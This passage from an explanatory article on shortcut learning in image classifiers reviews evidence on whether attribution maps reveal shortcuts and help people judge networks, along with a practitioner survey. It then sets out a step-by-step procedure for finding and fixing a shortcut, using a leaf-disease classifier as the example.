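The maps highlight a tag that the network uses (first row), but they also tend to highlight one that it ignores (second row), so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. Clark and colleagues found the same for watermarks. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it, which makes sense because a blur has no distinct object for a map to highlight.

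Adebayo and colleagues take the last row as evidence that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut when the pictures lack it. Their figures only partly support this. By their rule of thumb, a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 is weak, so for three of the four methods the two networks' maps differed. But maps from two normal networks trained separately might differ as much, and someone with a single suspect network has no normal one to compare it with. Even a real difference on untagged pictures wouldn't point to the tag, because those pictures don't contain it.

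A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), states in its title that some explanations "may be effective" at finding unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. The score measures whether explanations contain information about the shortcut, but a person may still be unable to find the shortcut from them.

### Whether maps help people

Adebayo and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of them had been told about possible shortcuts. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the most influential training examples, and some saw no explanation. A further group saw the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly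 a class score depends on a concept that the investigator defines with example pictures. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had been told about shortcuts and saw TCAV results rated the shortcut network below the middle of the scale. TCAV had an advantage, since someone has to name a concept before TCAV can test it. The maps were of some use. People who saw them rated the shortcut network one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw no explanation and hadn't been told about shortcuts rated both the same. But a rating of 3 indicates doubt rather than rejection, and a company that wanted to release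 the network might still do so.

Other studies have tested whether maps help people judge or predict a network's answers:

- Adebayo and colleagues cite a large 2021 study by Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen, in which maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who used the maps did worse than the network alone.
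- HIVE, a 2022 evaluation by Kim and colleagues, found that explanations made people trust a network's answers even when these were wrong, and that people could not reliably use them to tell right answers from wrong ones.
- Colin and colleagues, also in 2022, had people study a network's answers with maps and then predict its answers to new pictures. Maps helped when the network told huskies from wolves by the background, but not on a harder task with ImageNet pictures.

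An attribution map is most helpful when the shortcut is visible and in a consistent place, and the viewer has some reason to suspect it, as in the husky study by Ribeiro and colleagues. A map that highlights the object itself doesn't show which property of the object mattered, so people can still read their own reasoning into it.

### How practitioners use explanations

*Position*, the survey of explainability papers, also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Of these, 70.6 per cent had used feature attribution, covering 16 different techniques, and 52.9 per cent had wanted to debug a model. Ease of use was the most common reason for choosing a method, cited by 52.9 per cent, followed by popularity at 47.1 per cent. Only 29.4 per cent mentioned rigorous research support.

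Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem for 44.1 per cent of respondents, and 23.5 per cent hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The same share, 44.1 per cent, had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests only plausibility.

Even so, 44.1 per cent said the explanations had helped significantly and 32.4 per cent said moderately. The survey was small, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer it. The reported benefits may still be real, since people can learn about their data by looking closely at many examples. To find out how much the maps add, researchers would need to compare people who use them with people who spend the same time looking at the pictures without them.

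### A procedure for finding and fixing a shortcut

The successful investigations suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. Inspect many maps, including maps of correct answers.
2. State the suspected shortcut in words.
3. Alter that feature alone and measure how the output changes.
4. Test the network on data in which the feature no longer predicts the label.
5. Retrain the network, then repeat the earlier steps.

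The fruit growers' cooperative could start by averaging its maps for diseased leaves and sorting them into groups. Each map should explain the difference between the two logits, and the cooperative should use more than one method, since a saturated network can have a zero gradient at the mark. The people who look at the maps should also know how the pictures were collected. They might find the mark sooner from a list of photographers, cameras and dates than from any map.

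Attribution maps can't show some features clearly, so testing whether they are shortcuts requires another method. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one irrelevant property of an X-ray, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 cases in a dataset from the others, that property is a possible shortcut. Both properties were possible shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither was in any of the three datasets put together by medical professionals. A team can run this test before training anything, but it only shows that a shortcut is available, so the team still has to check whether its own network uses it.

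For the third step, the cooperative could paste the mark onto 100 pictures of healthy leaves and, as a control, paste a plain patch of the same size onto copies of the same pictures. If 95 pictures switch to "diseased" with the mark and 3 with the patch, the mark is clearly responsible. If none switch with the mark, the true rate for pictures of this kind is probably below 3 per cent. The cooperative should also erase the mark from pictures of diseased leaves, in case the network uses the mark only when some other feature is present.

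The same idea works for models that take both images and text. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* (2026) tests medical models by giving them the wrong image for a question. One of its measures is accuracy with the right images minus accuracy with shuffled ones. A model that scores 70 per cent with the right images and 68 per cent with shuffled ones is getting almost nothing from the images, even if it describes them convincingly.

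For the fourth step, the cooperative needs growers' phone pictures of both healthy and diseased leaves, with a reliable diagnosis for each. It should report accuracy separately for the two groups, because if 90 per cent of the growers' leaves are healthy, a network that labels every leaf healthy is right 90 per cent of the time. DeGrave and colleagues found that outside data can contain the same shortcut, so the cooperative should also check that no other obvious feature separates the two groups.

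Pahde and colleagues (2025) report in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that they found and reduced such biases on four medical datasets, in convolutional networks and vision transformers. The cooperative could erase the mark from all its pictures or paste it onto the healthy ones too. Either change would stop the mark from predicting the disease, but one photographer took all the pictures of diseased leaves, so her camera, lighting and background soil might still predict it. New pictures from several other people would deal with these features too, if the same people photographed both diseased and healthy leaves. Retraining may take several attempts, so the cooperative should keep some of the growers' pictures aside for the final test and not use them to choose between fixes.
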